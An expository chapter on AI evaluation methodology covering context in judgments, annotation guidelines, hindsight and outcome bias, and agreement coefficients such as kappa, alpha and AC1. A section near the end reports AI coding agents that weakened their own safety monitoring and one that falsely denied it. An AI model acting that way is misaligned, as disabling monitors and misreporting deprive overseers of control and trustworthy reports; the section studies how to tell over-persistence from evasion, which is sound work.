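Users often leave out facts that a good answer depends on. For example, whether coffee is good for someone may depend on their blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when evaluators receive these missing facts. They started with 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test language models, and kept the 1,881 that three models all labeled as needing more context. Models then wrote follow-up questions and possible answers for each prompt, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes".

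People and LLM judges compared pairs of replies under three conditions. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two models from 2024, were as follows. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the context | People preferred GPT-4o / Gemini | LLM judges preferred GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Evaluators only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Models and evaluators | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

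The winner in the last row differs from the winner in the first, but the models had written new replies using the context. The change therefore mainly shows that GPT-4o adapted better to the information about the user, not that the first preference was wrong. The middle row is a cleaner test of the evaluators because the replies were the same as in the first row. People's preferences hardly changed, while the LLM judges' preference reversed. The human figures are also based on fewer than 100 prompts each. Gemini's original lead among people works out at 40 wins to 33, which could easily be chance.

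Context also made evaluators more consistent. Across three pairs of models, agreement rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points among people and 3 to 11 among LLM judges. All the increases among the judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six among people was. With context, both groups mentioned style, length and tone less often when explaining their choices.

Later work shows similar effects with newer models. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o on programming problems. One analysis counted a problem as a tie if both models solved it. In this analysis, GPT-5.1 won on 3% of problems with the original prompts, 4% with control prompts, and 31% with prompts personalised for an imagined AI researcher. The extra wins therefore came from problems that at least one model failed, not from a preference between two correct solutions. Testing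 only with standard prompts can miss differences that matter to a particular kind of user.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) examined health and financial advice from three chatbots. An LLM judge scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a specific user whose profile a professional had written. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with a chronic illness, little money and no one to help them, scores for the same replies fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

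They then added up to five facts about the user to the question. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but were still about a point lower than when the judge did not see the profile. No human experts checked these scores, and the judge may have marked down any reply shown alongside a long list of hardships. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a single safety score for an average user could still hide a problem for the people most at risk.

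### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

Even when annotators have the same context, the evaluator must decide whether to ask for their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues call guidelines that invite annotators' own views descriptive, and guidelines that impose one reading prescriptive. Their hate speech experiment had three groups. Two decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and the group given full guidelines agreed far more than the group given a short definition. The 20 annotators in the third, descriptive group instead answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"

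Kappa was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.15 in the group with a short definition, and 0.78 in the group with full guidelines. The short definition and an official-sounding question therefore produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt. Many evaluations use instructions like those given to the short-definition group, and their labels are hard to interpret because annotators have neither given their own views freely nor learned a common rule.

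Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be what the evaluator wants to measure, and a majority vote would discard it. But the evaluator needs enough annotators to represent the people whose views matter, and still has to separate sincere opinions from mistakes. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, so the evaluator should correct the label or rewrite the guideline. Anyone can read and object to a written rule, but the people who write it may leave out minority views.

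Descriptive guidelines need a fixed context too. If one annotator imagines a toddler and another imagines an adult, their different labels aren't evidence that they disagree about safety.

A prescriptive guideline may also fail to control an LLM judge. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their labels when they should have changed more than 15%. When the same rules defined categories called "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many labels. This suggests the judges could apply the rules but tended to rely instead on what they had learned about safety in training. Evaluators can check for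 this by reversing a rule and seeing whether the judge's labels change.

### One reply, three labels

Suppose a user asks the health assistant whether they can take two paracetamol tablets now, and it answers, "Yes, two 500 mg tablets is a normal dose for an adult." The right label for this answer depends on what the annotator sees.

| What the annotator sees | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply | Safe | The dose is normal for an adult. |
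| The whole conversation, in which the user said they took a cold remedy an hour ago | Unsafe | Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, and the assistant did not ask about this one. |
| The conversation and a pharmacy record that the assistant could not see | Safe | This remedy contained no paracetamol. |

The third label is the best guide to whether this user was in danger. The second is the best guide to how well the assistant behaved, since it had no way of knowing that the remedy was harmless. If the makers want to measure the assistant's behaviour, they could write:

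> Read the whole conversation up to and including the reply. Judge the reply using only what the assistant could see when it answered, not what you know about the user from elsewhere or what happened later. If the user has not given their age, assume they are an adult. If the conversation gives a reason to think the advice could be dangerous, and the assistant neither asks about it nor warns the user, choose "unsafe". Apply this rule even if you would be more or less cautious. Choose "cannot tell" only if part of the conversation is missing or unreadable.

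Under this guideline the paracetamol reply is unsafe, even though the user would have come to no harm.

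## Labels given after the outcome is known

The pharmacy record in the paracetamol example contained a fact that the assistant never had. Evaluators often learn such facts because they review a reply later, when the user may already have recovered, complained or gone to hospital. A retrospective label is one that a person assigns after learning about later events, or that an evaluator derives from the events themselves.

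### Three kinds of retrospective label

The most familiar label of this kind is a reviewer's judgment of an earlier decision. For example, a doctor learns that a user with a headache turned out to have meningitis, and then decides whether the assistant's advice to rest was safe. Knowing the outcome helps the doctor judge whether the advice contributed to the harm, but makes it harder to judge whether the advice was reasonable at the time.

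Evaluators can also derive a label from a later event, without anyone judging the decision. A researcher who studies online arguments might label a conversation's opening messages "going wrong" because the conversation later ended in insults. A model can learn from such labels to predict which openings tend to come before a fight, but the labels don't show that the opening messages were objectionable. If the makers of the health assistant counted every conversation followed by a hospital visit as a failure, they would penalise a reply that told a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

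Finally, evaluators can ask the people involved what they remember. A month later, users can report whether they took the tablets, which no log records, and what they understood the assistant to mean. The log is more reliable than a user's memory as a record of what the assistant wrote.

### How the ending changes the judgment

Reviewers who know the outcome are prone to two biases. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning an outcome, how well one could have predicted it. Outcome bias is letting the result unfairly change one's opinion of the decision that led to it. A reviewer who thinks anyone could have spotted the meningitis may be showing hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts that nobody could have spotted it but still marks the advice down is showing outcome bias. Both biases are common well beyond medicine. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites evidence that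 basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gives them little information.

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues gave each supervisor six invented cases. Every case had two plausible diagnoses, and the trainee treated one without considering or testing for the other. In one case, the trainee gave antibiotics for pneumonia to a patient who was short of breath and never checked for a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions that differed only in the final sentence, where the patient either recovered or got worse because the trainee had chosen the wrong diagnosis. Each supervisor read three cases with good endings and three with bad ones.

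The supervisors scored the trainee's performance from 1 to 10, giving an average of 6.26 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so one sentence about the patient moved the average from a pass to a fail. A low score may have been fair, since the trainee had made a mistake in both versions, but it was unfair for the scores to differ by a full point because of the ending.

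The supervisors' written comments would not have revealed the bias. On average, 97% of their points were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, but they found more to criticise after a bad outcome. Writing the comments didn't correct the bias either, because the supervisors gave about the same scores when they rated the trainees again afterwards. An evaluator who asks annotators for reasons may therefore get sensible reasons for a biased label.

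The supervisors have a weak defense, because results are some evidence about decisions. A supervisor who is unsure how often such patients have a clot learns something from hearing that this one did, but one patient is very weak evidence of how common clots are. This defense is much stronger when an evaluator has thousands of outcomes to compare.

The size of the bias also depends on the question asked. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents and varied whether the patient suffered little harm, suffered severe harm or died. Ratings of how responsible the staff were rose from 2.99 out of 5 after little harm to 3.25 after a death, while ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4. Experts in patient safety showed less bias than other participants, but ten of the 41 experts recommended punishing staff after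 a death, compared with six after little harm.

Replacing the reviewers with an LLM judge may not help. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites studies in which language models' judgments also shifted with the outcome, as well as work that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from withholding it. Earlier scores can sway LLM judges too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested an explicit warning in one case and found that it did not reduce this effect.

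### Reviewers who know the outcome still disagree

Reviewers can disagree even when they know what happened. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), Forster, Taljaard and colleagues asked 30 physicians to review 319 cases in which a patient had developed a new or worse problem after leaving hospital. The physicians rated from 1 to 6 how far medical care, rather than the illness, had caused the problem. A rating of 4 or more counted as an "adverse event".

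All 30 physicians had received standard training, but their overall kappa was only 0.28. One found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another found them in 68%. All 30 agreed that seven cases were not adverse events, but none was rated an adverse event by every physician. Their experience of reviewing cases, country and attitude to patient safety did not significantly predict their ratings.

These physicians had to know the outcome to judge what caused the problem, so the study can't show how much that knowledge affected their ratings. Some of the information in the case reports came from patients or their relatives, including what they had been told was the cause, so the physicians were relying partly on other people's recollections and explanations.

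### Hindsight labels and belief labels

As in the paracetamol example, even an unbiased reviewer has to choose between judging a decision by the facts and judging it by what the decision-maker could know. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) defines a label for each. A hindsight label scores every possible action by its loss given the true state, which the evaluator learns later. A belief label scores every action by its expected loss given the evidence available at the time. To calculate it, the evaluator multiplies the action's loss in each possible state by the probability of that state and adds up the results.

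Mohammadi Ruzbahani applies these labels to simulated faults in a chemical plant. The readings from a group of sensors stop changing, either because a network link has failed or because the module that digitises the readings has frozen. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. If the operator chooses the wrong repair, the plant keeps running on old readings while it drifts towards a shutdown. The operator can trace the link first, which takes two minutes and usually shows which part is faulty.

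Suppose there is a 60% chance that the link has failed and a 40% chance that the module has frozen. The penalty is 2 points for the right repair, 102 for the wrong one because the plant shuts down, and 0.2 for a trace, which always finds the fault.

| First action | Cost if the link failed | Cost if the module froze | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the link | 2 | 102 | 42 |
| Replace the module | 102 | 2 | 62 |
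| Trace the link, then make the right repair | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The belief labels are the expected costs in the last column, where tracing is the best choice by a wide margin. The hindsight labels are the costs in one of the two middle columns, depending on which fault turns out to be the real one. Tracing is not the best choice in either of those columns, because someone who already knew the fault would go straight to the repair.

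This would be true however expensive a shutdown was. Once the evaluator knows the true state, the best direct action has some cost *m*. An investigation that costs *g* can at best lead to that same action, for a total of *g* + *m*, which is more than *m* whenever *g* is above zero. An evaluator who scores decisions against hindsight labels can therefore never recognise a well-timed investigation as the best choice.

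The simulations produced a few exceptions because fixed rules controlled what happened after the first action, and investigating first sometimes improved their results. Gathering evidence was still the best choice in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all decisions under hindsight labels. Under belief labels, it was best in 15.5% of the decisions where the two faults looked alike. In a harder set of incidents, the figure was 33.1% when the sensors had no backup channel.

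Hindsight costs are still useful for comparing policies because, as Mohammadi Ruzbahani points out, their averages are unbiased. Over 100 faults, 60 in the link and 40 in the module, an operator who always starts by repairing the link loses an average of 42 points, while one who always traces first loses 2.2. But if the evaluator counts how often each operator chose the best action in hindsight, the first operator scores 60 out of 100 and the second scores zero.

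The health assistant faces a similar choice when a user with back pain asks whether to take ibuprofen. It can answer at once, or first ask, "Do you take any other medicines?" An immediate "yes" would have been quicker if the user takes none, as would an immediate "no" if the user takes warfarin. The question looks like a waste of time in both cases, so makers who score replies this way might remove it.

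Belief labels require knowing the probability of each possible cause. Mohammadi Ruzbahani could calculate these probabilities because the simulator's settings determined them, but had to run each ambiguous incident again with the other fault. Doctors reviewing real conversations would have to estimate the probabilities and might disagree about them. Decision rules trained on belief labels tolerated moderate errors in the probabilities, but rules trained on labels that treated one cause as certain did worse than those trained on hindsight labels.

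### Later information in replays of old data

Another way to evaluate a system is to give it an old question with only the information available at the time. This works only if no later information leaks in. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits this kind of leakage in systems that search a collection of tables and texts and keep a memory of earlier searches.

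Evaluators usually freeze the collection as it was on some past date. But if they build the memory from the complete log, it will include searches made after that date. Zhou and colleagues ran each search twice on the same frozen collection, once with a memory of earlier searches only and once with later ones included. Including the later searches raised recall, the share of relevant items the system found, by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points.

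The leak also made a harmful kind of memory look less harmful. When this memory used only earlier searches, it produced worse results than no memory. Including later searches hid between 32.7% and 48.4% of that harm. Most of these tests used an artificial order of searches, but the leak also raised the score by 2.72 points with real dates.

The makers of the health assistant could make the same mistake if the assistant keeps notes on each user. Suppose they replay a question from March with today's notes, which mention that a doctor found a blood clot in April. The assistant will seem better at spotting clots than it is. Removing the later notes would fix this unless the model had learned about the case in training. Zhou and colleagues' audit does not cover that kind of leak.

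### Starting from the bad endings

Reviewers can also go wrong by choosing cases based on their outcomes. Suppose 10,000 people ask the assistant about a headache, and it soundly advises them all to take a painkiller, rest, and see a doctor if the pain gets worse or lasts more than three days. Ten of them turn out to have a rare illness that needed treatment the same day. A reviewer who selects only the cases that ended badly sees that the advice failed in all ten, even though it failed just 0.1% of the people who received it.

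If the makers reacted by sending everyone with a headache to hospital, they would help ten people and send 9,990 others unnecessarily. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the illness is and how much harm the unnecessary visits do. The reviewer can't weigh one against the other from the ten files alone.

The cases that ended badly may still contain a useful clue. Suppose eight of the ten people who had the illness had mentioned a stiff neck. If most of the other 9,990 people had mentioned one too, the symptom would do little to identify the illness. But if only 40 of them had, then 8 of the 48 people with a stiff neck had the illness, or one in six, and the advice would not have been sound for those 48 people after all. The reviewer can learn this only by also checking the files of people for whom things ended well.

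Choosing conversations because they ended badly also misses bad advice that happened to do no harm. If the assistant told other users to take a double dose and they were all fine, their conversations would not be among the ten.

Organisations have good reasons to investigate deaths first, and people want them to. In Lea and colleagues' experiment, ratings of how important it was to investigate rose from 4.09 out of 5 after little harm to 4.73 after a death. But cases chosen this way have the same limitation as user complaints. All 319 cases in Forster and colleagues' study involved a poor outcome, so the study could not measure how often similar care had ended well.

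### AI agents reviewed after the fact

The same problems arise when developers review what AI agents have done. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told a user that it had not weakened them.

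OpenAI suggested that the agents' conduct could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that they had pursued their tasks too doggedly, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, called the conduct "lying".

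Reviewers can establish from logs that an agent weakened the monitoring and that its denial was false. But "over-persistence" and "evasion" are competing explanations of why it acted, and both fit the same actions. "Lying" normally implies that the agent knew its statement was false. Asking the agent is unlikely to resolve the dispute, because an agent that has given a false account of its actions is an unreliable source on its reasons.

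Outcome bias could affect these labels as well. OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If serious damage had gone unnoticed while the monitoring was weak, reviewers would probably have used harsher words, although the agents would have made the same choices.

The incidents are also a selected sample. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) introduced reports on "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Such reports can't show how often agents receive similar instructions and leave the monitoring alone.

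Developers could help distinguish the explanations by giving agents many tasks in which the easiest solution removes either a monitor or an equally inconvenient component unrelated to oversight. Over-persistence would be the more likely explanation if the agents removed both equally often, and evasion would be more likely if they mostly removed monitors. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

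### Keeping the outcome out of the label

The makers of the health assistant can prevent much of this trouble by saving the conversation, the model version, and any notes or documents the assistant could use at the moment of each decision. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording when the system first observed each item in its memory, and rejecting any replay that uses an item first observed after the decision. The makers have to start saving records before they know which cases will matter, so they end up storing a great deal of private health information. A saved record also omits whatever the assistant could have learned by asking questions, so reviewers still need to consider whether it should have asked.

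Reviewers can then label the frozen record without knowing the outcome, but someone else has to remove every trace of the outcome first, including the user's worried message the next morning. Reviewers may still guess that a case ended badly if they only receive cases that did. Hiding the outcome also prevents them from judging whether the advice caused harm.

Another option is to collect one label before revealing the outcome and another afterwards. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) had groups of doctors discuss a psychiatric case and told them the outcome halfway through. In preliminary results from ten participants, the doctors kept their preferred treatment plans but saw the case differently. Those who learned that the patient had killed someone placed more emphasis on signs of danger to others than they had before.

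Collecting labels both before and after reviewers learn the outcome shows how their judgments change, but it takes longer, and reviewers may stick to their first answer to appear consistent. Some changes are justified. For example, a doctor who reads about the illness after learning the outcome may discover a warning sign that the assistant should have recognised. Reviewers should therefore record what changed their mind and whether the assistant could have known it.

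Evaluators can also label the decision and the result separately, which takes little extra work and lets them record "unsafe advice, no harm done". But separate labels are not enough if the reviewer already knows the result. In Van Sassen and colleagues' study, supervisors were scoring only the trainee's performance, and the outcome still affected their scores. The reviewer should label the decision before learning the result, or a different person should label the result.

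Finally, reviewers should read some cases that ended well. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* (2026) recommends that surgeons discuss their successes too, and ask, "Did we get this right for the right reasons?" Most of these cases will be uneventful, so reviewers can read a random sample. Suppose 10 of last month's 10,000 conversations ended badly. The makers could review all 10, along with 200 chosen at random from the other 9,990. If 4 of the 200 contain unsafe advice, about 200 users probably received unsafe advice and came to no harm. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 500.

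## Measuring how far annotators agree

When annotators label the same items independently, an evaluator can measure how far they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators gave the same label. Suppose two pharmacists each label 200 of the health assistant's replies. They both label 80 replies "unsafe" and another 80 "safe", and they disagree on the remaining 40. Their raw agreement is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

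Two annotators who labeled replies at random would still agree on some of them. If each marked a random half of the replies unsafe, they would agree about 50% of the time, so 80% agreement would be much better than chance. If each marked a random 5% unsafe, they would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), and 80% agreement would be worse than chance. Evaluators therefore usually report a chance-corrected coefficient alongside the raw agreement rate.

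### Coefficients that correct for chance

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement the annotators would reach by labelling at random while keeping their own label frequencies. To find *p*ₑ, the evaluator multiplies the two annotators' shares for each label and adds up the products. Each pharmacist called half the replies unsafe, so *p*ₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60. The pharmacists' agreement was therefore 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A negative kappa means the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict.

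Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators, who can be different people for different items. It starts with the share of pairs of annotators who agree about item *i*:

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

where *n* is the number of annotators per item and *n*ᵢⱼ is how many of them chose label *j*. If three annotators split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so *P*ᵢ is 1/3. The average of *P*ᵢ over all items replaces *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels.

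Suppose three annotators label 100 replies. All three choose "safe" for 70 and "unsafe" for 10, while 15 replies get one vote for "unsafe" and 5 get two. The average pairwise agreement is 0.867. "Unsafe" makes up 18.3% of the labels, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.701. Fleiss' kappa is therefore 0.55.

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha does not, so it suits projects in which some annotators skip items or leave early:

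α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between pairs drawn from the whole collection, regardless of item. For unordered labels, a pair's disagreement is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. The calculation excludes items with only one label.

When two annotators label everything, alpha is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa, as the formulas in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* show. Scott's pi is an older coefficient that averages the two annotators' label frequencies before calculating chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha with kappa in this case, but kappa and pi usually differ only slightly. In AgreeStat's example, kappa is 0.51 and pi is 0.50, even though one annotator uses a label for 55 of 100 items and the other for 40.

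### Giving credit for near misses

Two annotators who score a reply 4 and 5 out of 5 disagree less than two who score it 1 and 5. Weighted kappa takes this into account by multiplying each disagreement by a weight:

κ*w* = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the number of items that one annotator scored *i* and the other scored *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Linear weights equal the distance between the scores, and quadratic weights equal its square. Suppose two annotators score 90 replies from 1 to 3:

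| | Second annotator: 1 | Second annotator: 2 | Second annotator: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| First annotator: 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First annotator: 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Ordinary kappa is 0.33 for this table. Linear weights raise it to 0.50 and quadratic weights to 0.67, because neither annotator gave a 1 to a reply that the other scored 3. An evaluator could double kappa by changing the weights, so they should choose the weights before seeing the labels.

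Alpha can also use distances between scores. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated on a five-point scale how similar pairs of model responses were. Not every annotator rated every pair, so the researchers used the ordinal version of alpha. It was 0.606 for similarity of form, 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Two annotators' ratings of meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, but annotators choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time if they used all five scores equally often, and more often if they favoured neighbouring scores.

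Correlation cannot replace these coefficients. If one annotator scores every reply exactly one point higher than another annotator does, their scores correlate perfectly, although they never give the same score.

| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, unordered labels, no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more annotators, unordered labels, equal numbers per item | Fleiss' kappa |
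| Missing labels or unequal numbers per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two annotators, ordered scale, no gaps | Weighted kappa |
| More annotators or missing labels, ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal distances |
| Continuous scores | Intraclass correlation, or alpha with interval distances |

### When one label is rare

Most replies from a good health assistant are safe. Suppose the two pharmacists label another 200 replies and find far fewer problems, but disagree just as often.

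| | Balanced sample | Skewed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both "unsafe" | 80 | 5 |
| Both "safe" | 80 | 155 |
| Only the first pharmacist "unsafe" | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second pharmacist "unsafe" | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 0.500 | 0.781 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Agreement specific to "unsafe" | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the skewed sample, each pharmacist marks 25 of the 200 replies (12.5%) unsafe. Expected agreement is 0.125² + 0.875² = 0.781, so their observed agreement of 0.80 is barely better than chance.

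The last row shows agreement for one label at a time. If both annotators gave a label to *a* items and only one of them gave it to *b* + *c* items, the agreement specific to that label is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*). For "unsafe", this is the chance that a randomly chosen "unsafe" label matches the other pharmacist's label for the same item. It is 0.80 (160/200) in the balanced sample and 0.20 (10/50) in the skewed one, where agreement specific to "safe" is 0.89 (310/350).

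Kappa tends to fall as one label comes to dominate, which is known as the prevalence problem. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme example. If only one of 100 posts is hate speech, and one annotator finds it while the other marks every post harmless, they agree 99% of the time but their kappa is 0. The researchers decided to track raw agreement instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that skewed labels are common in safety evaluation, and reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha.

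### Is the low kappa misleading?

Critics of kappa think 0.09 misrepresents two people who agreed on four replies out of five. In AgreeStat's chapter from his textbook, the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that Cohen's *p*ₑ measures chance agreement only if the annotators' labels are independent. For the skewed sample, the formula attributes about 153 shared "safe" labels to chance. But many of those replies might just tell a user to wash a cut with soap and water, which both pharmacists could recognise as safe without guessing.

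Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that annotators guess on only some items and that a more even split between the labels indicates more guessing. It has the same form as kappa but uses *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items marked unsafe, averaged over the two annotators. In the skewed sample, *p*ₑ is 0.219 and AC1 is 0.74.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. In its data on personality disorders, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 but an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnosis. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a coefficient such as AC1 when one label applies to more than 60% of items.

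Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that kappa should fall when one label dominates, because high raw agreement is then easier to reach. They also note that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent annotators would disagree, which makes it a strange baseline for agreement. If each pharmacist had marked a random 12.5% of the replies unsafe, their kappa would be 0 on average, but their AC1 would be about 0.72, almost as high as the 0.74 for their real labels.

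Vach and Gerke's own example counts even more strongly against AC1. Applied to the 200 replies, each pharmacist marks 20 as unsafe, but they never mark the same one. Raw agreement is again 80%, the lowest possible with those label frequencies. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76, slightly higher than when the pharmacists agreed on five unsafe replies.

Kappa's critics have a better argument if the aim is to measure annotators' skill. Suppose two pharmacists each catch 90% of unsafe replies and pass 90% of safe ones, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the replies are unsafe but only 0.25 if 5% are, although their skill and their raw agreement of 82% are the same in both cases. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use kappa to compare the skill of annotators who worked on samples with very different shares of unsafe replies.

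The "unsafe" labels are less trustworthy when only 5% of replies are unsafe. About two thirds of these labels are false alarms, and when one pharmacist marks a reply unsafe, the other agrees only 36% of the time. The low kappa correctly reflects this problem, which matters to makers who want to count unsafe replies or find and fix them. Agreement specific to "unsafe" shows the problem more clearly, without assuming how often the pharmacists would agree by chance.

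### Missed diagnoses in general practice

Annotators can have a good overall agreement coefficient but agree poorly on the label that matters most, as a large medical study shows. For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues had pairs of general practitioners independently review the records of 2,064 consultations in England. The reviewers decided whether each consultation involved no new diagnosis, a new and accurate diagnosis, or a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis. Their labels were retrospective, because they could read at least nine months of later notes.

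The reviewers agreed on 79.4% of consultations, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies. But the first reviewer found missed opportunities in 136 consultations and the second in 106, with only 35 consultations in common.

Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues report agreement on 35 of the 207 consultations that either reviewer marked, or 16.9%. This is the overlap, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*). The formula for specific agreement counts each shared case twice because it carries two labels, which gives 70 / (136 + 106), or 28.9%. Both figures are correct, but comparing one study's overlap with another's specific agreement could suggest a difference where none exists.

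The overall kappa was high because 94% of the labels belonged to the other two categories, so it mainly measured whether the reviewers agreed that there had been a new diagnosis. Merging those two categories raises raw agreement to 91.7% but lowers kappa to 0.25. AC1 for the merged data is 0.91.

The reviewers also met regularly to discuss cases that either had marked as missed opportunities. From the first half of the reviewing to the second, their overall independent agreement rose from 75.6% to 83.3%, but their overlap on missed opportunities fell from 19.8% to 13.2%. The fall may be chance, since the second overlap figure is based on only 91 consultations, but a team tracking only overall agreement would have concluded that the discussions were working.

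After discussion, the pairs agreed on 89 missed opportunities. Agreement reached through discussion helps to settle individual cases, but it does not show that two reviewers would independently choose the same label. Evaluators should calculate agreement from the labels annotators gave before they talked.

### Where the thresholds come from

The most familiar scale for judging kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977). They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but thought them useful.

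Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set a stricter standard that social scientists often follow. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual minimum for kappa at 0.6. A coefficient of 0.63, like the one for the general practitioners, is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch, acceptable by the *Guide*'s standard, and too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's.

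These limits are conventions, and no calculation shows that labels become usable at 0.667. The consequences of a mistake matter more in deciding how much agreement to require. The makers of the health assistant should demand better agreement on whether a dose is dangerous than on whether a reply sounds friendly.

The number of labels also affects kappa. Suppose two annotators each choose the right label 85% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other labels. With two equally common labels their kappa is 0.49, but with ten it is 0.69, so equally accurate annotators can have "moderate" agreement in one project and "substantial" agreement in another.

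Using the Landis and Koch scale for AC1 makes the problem worse, because switching to AC1 would move the skewed sample from "slight" to "substantial" agreement with no change in the labels. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this, as do Vach and Gerke.

### Attaching a confidence interval

Another 200 replies would produce a somewhat different kappa. An evaluator can estimate how different with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 200 replies at random from the original 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each reply keeps all its labels. The evaluator calculates kappa for this new sample and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas form a 95% confidence interval.

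Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples and obtained an interval of 0.60 to 0.66. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) resampled whole texts 10,000 times, which kept related labels together.

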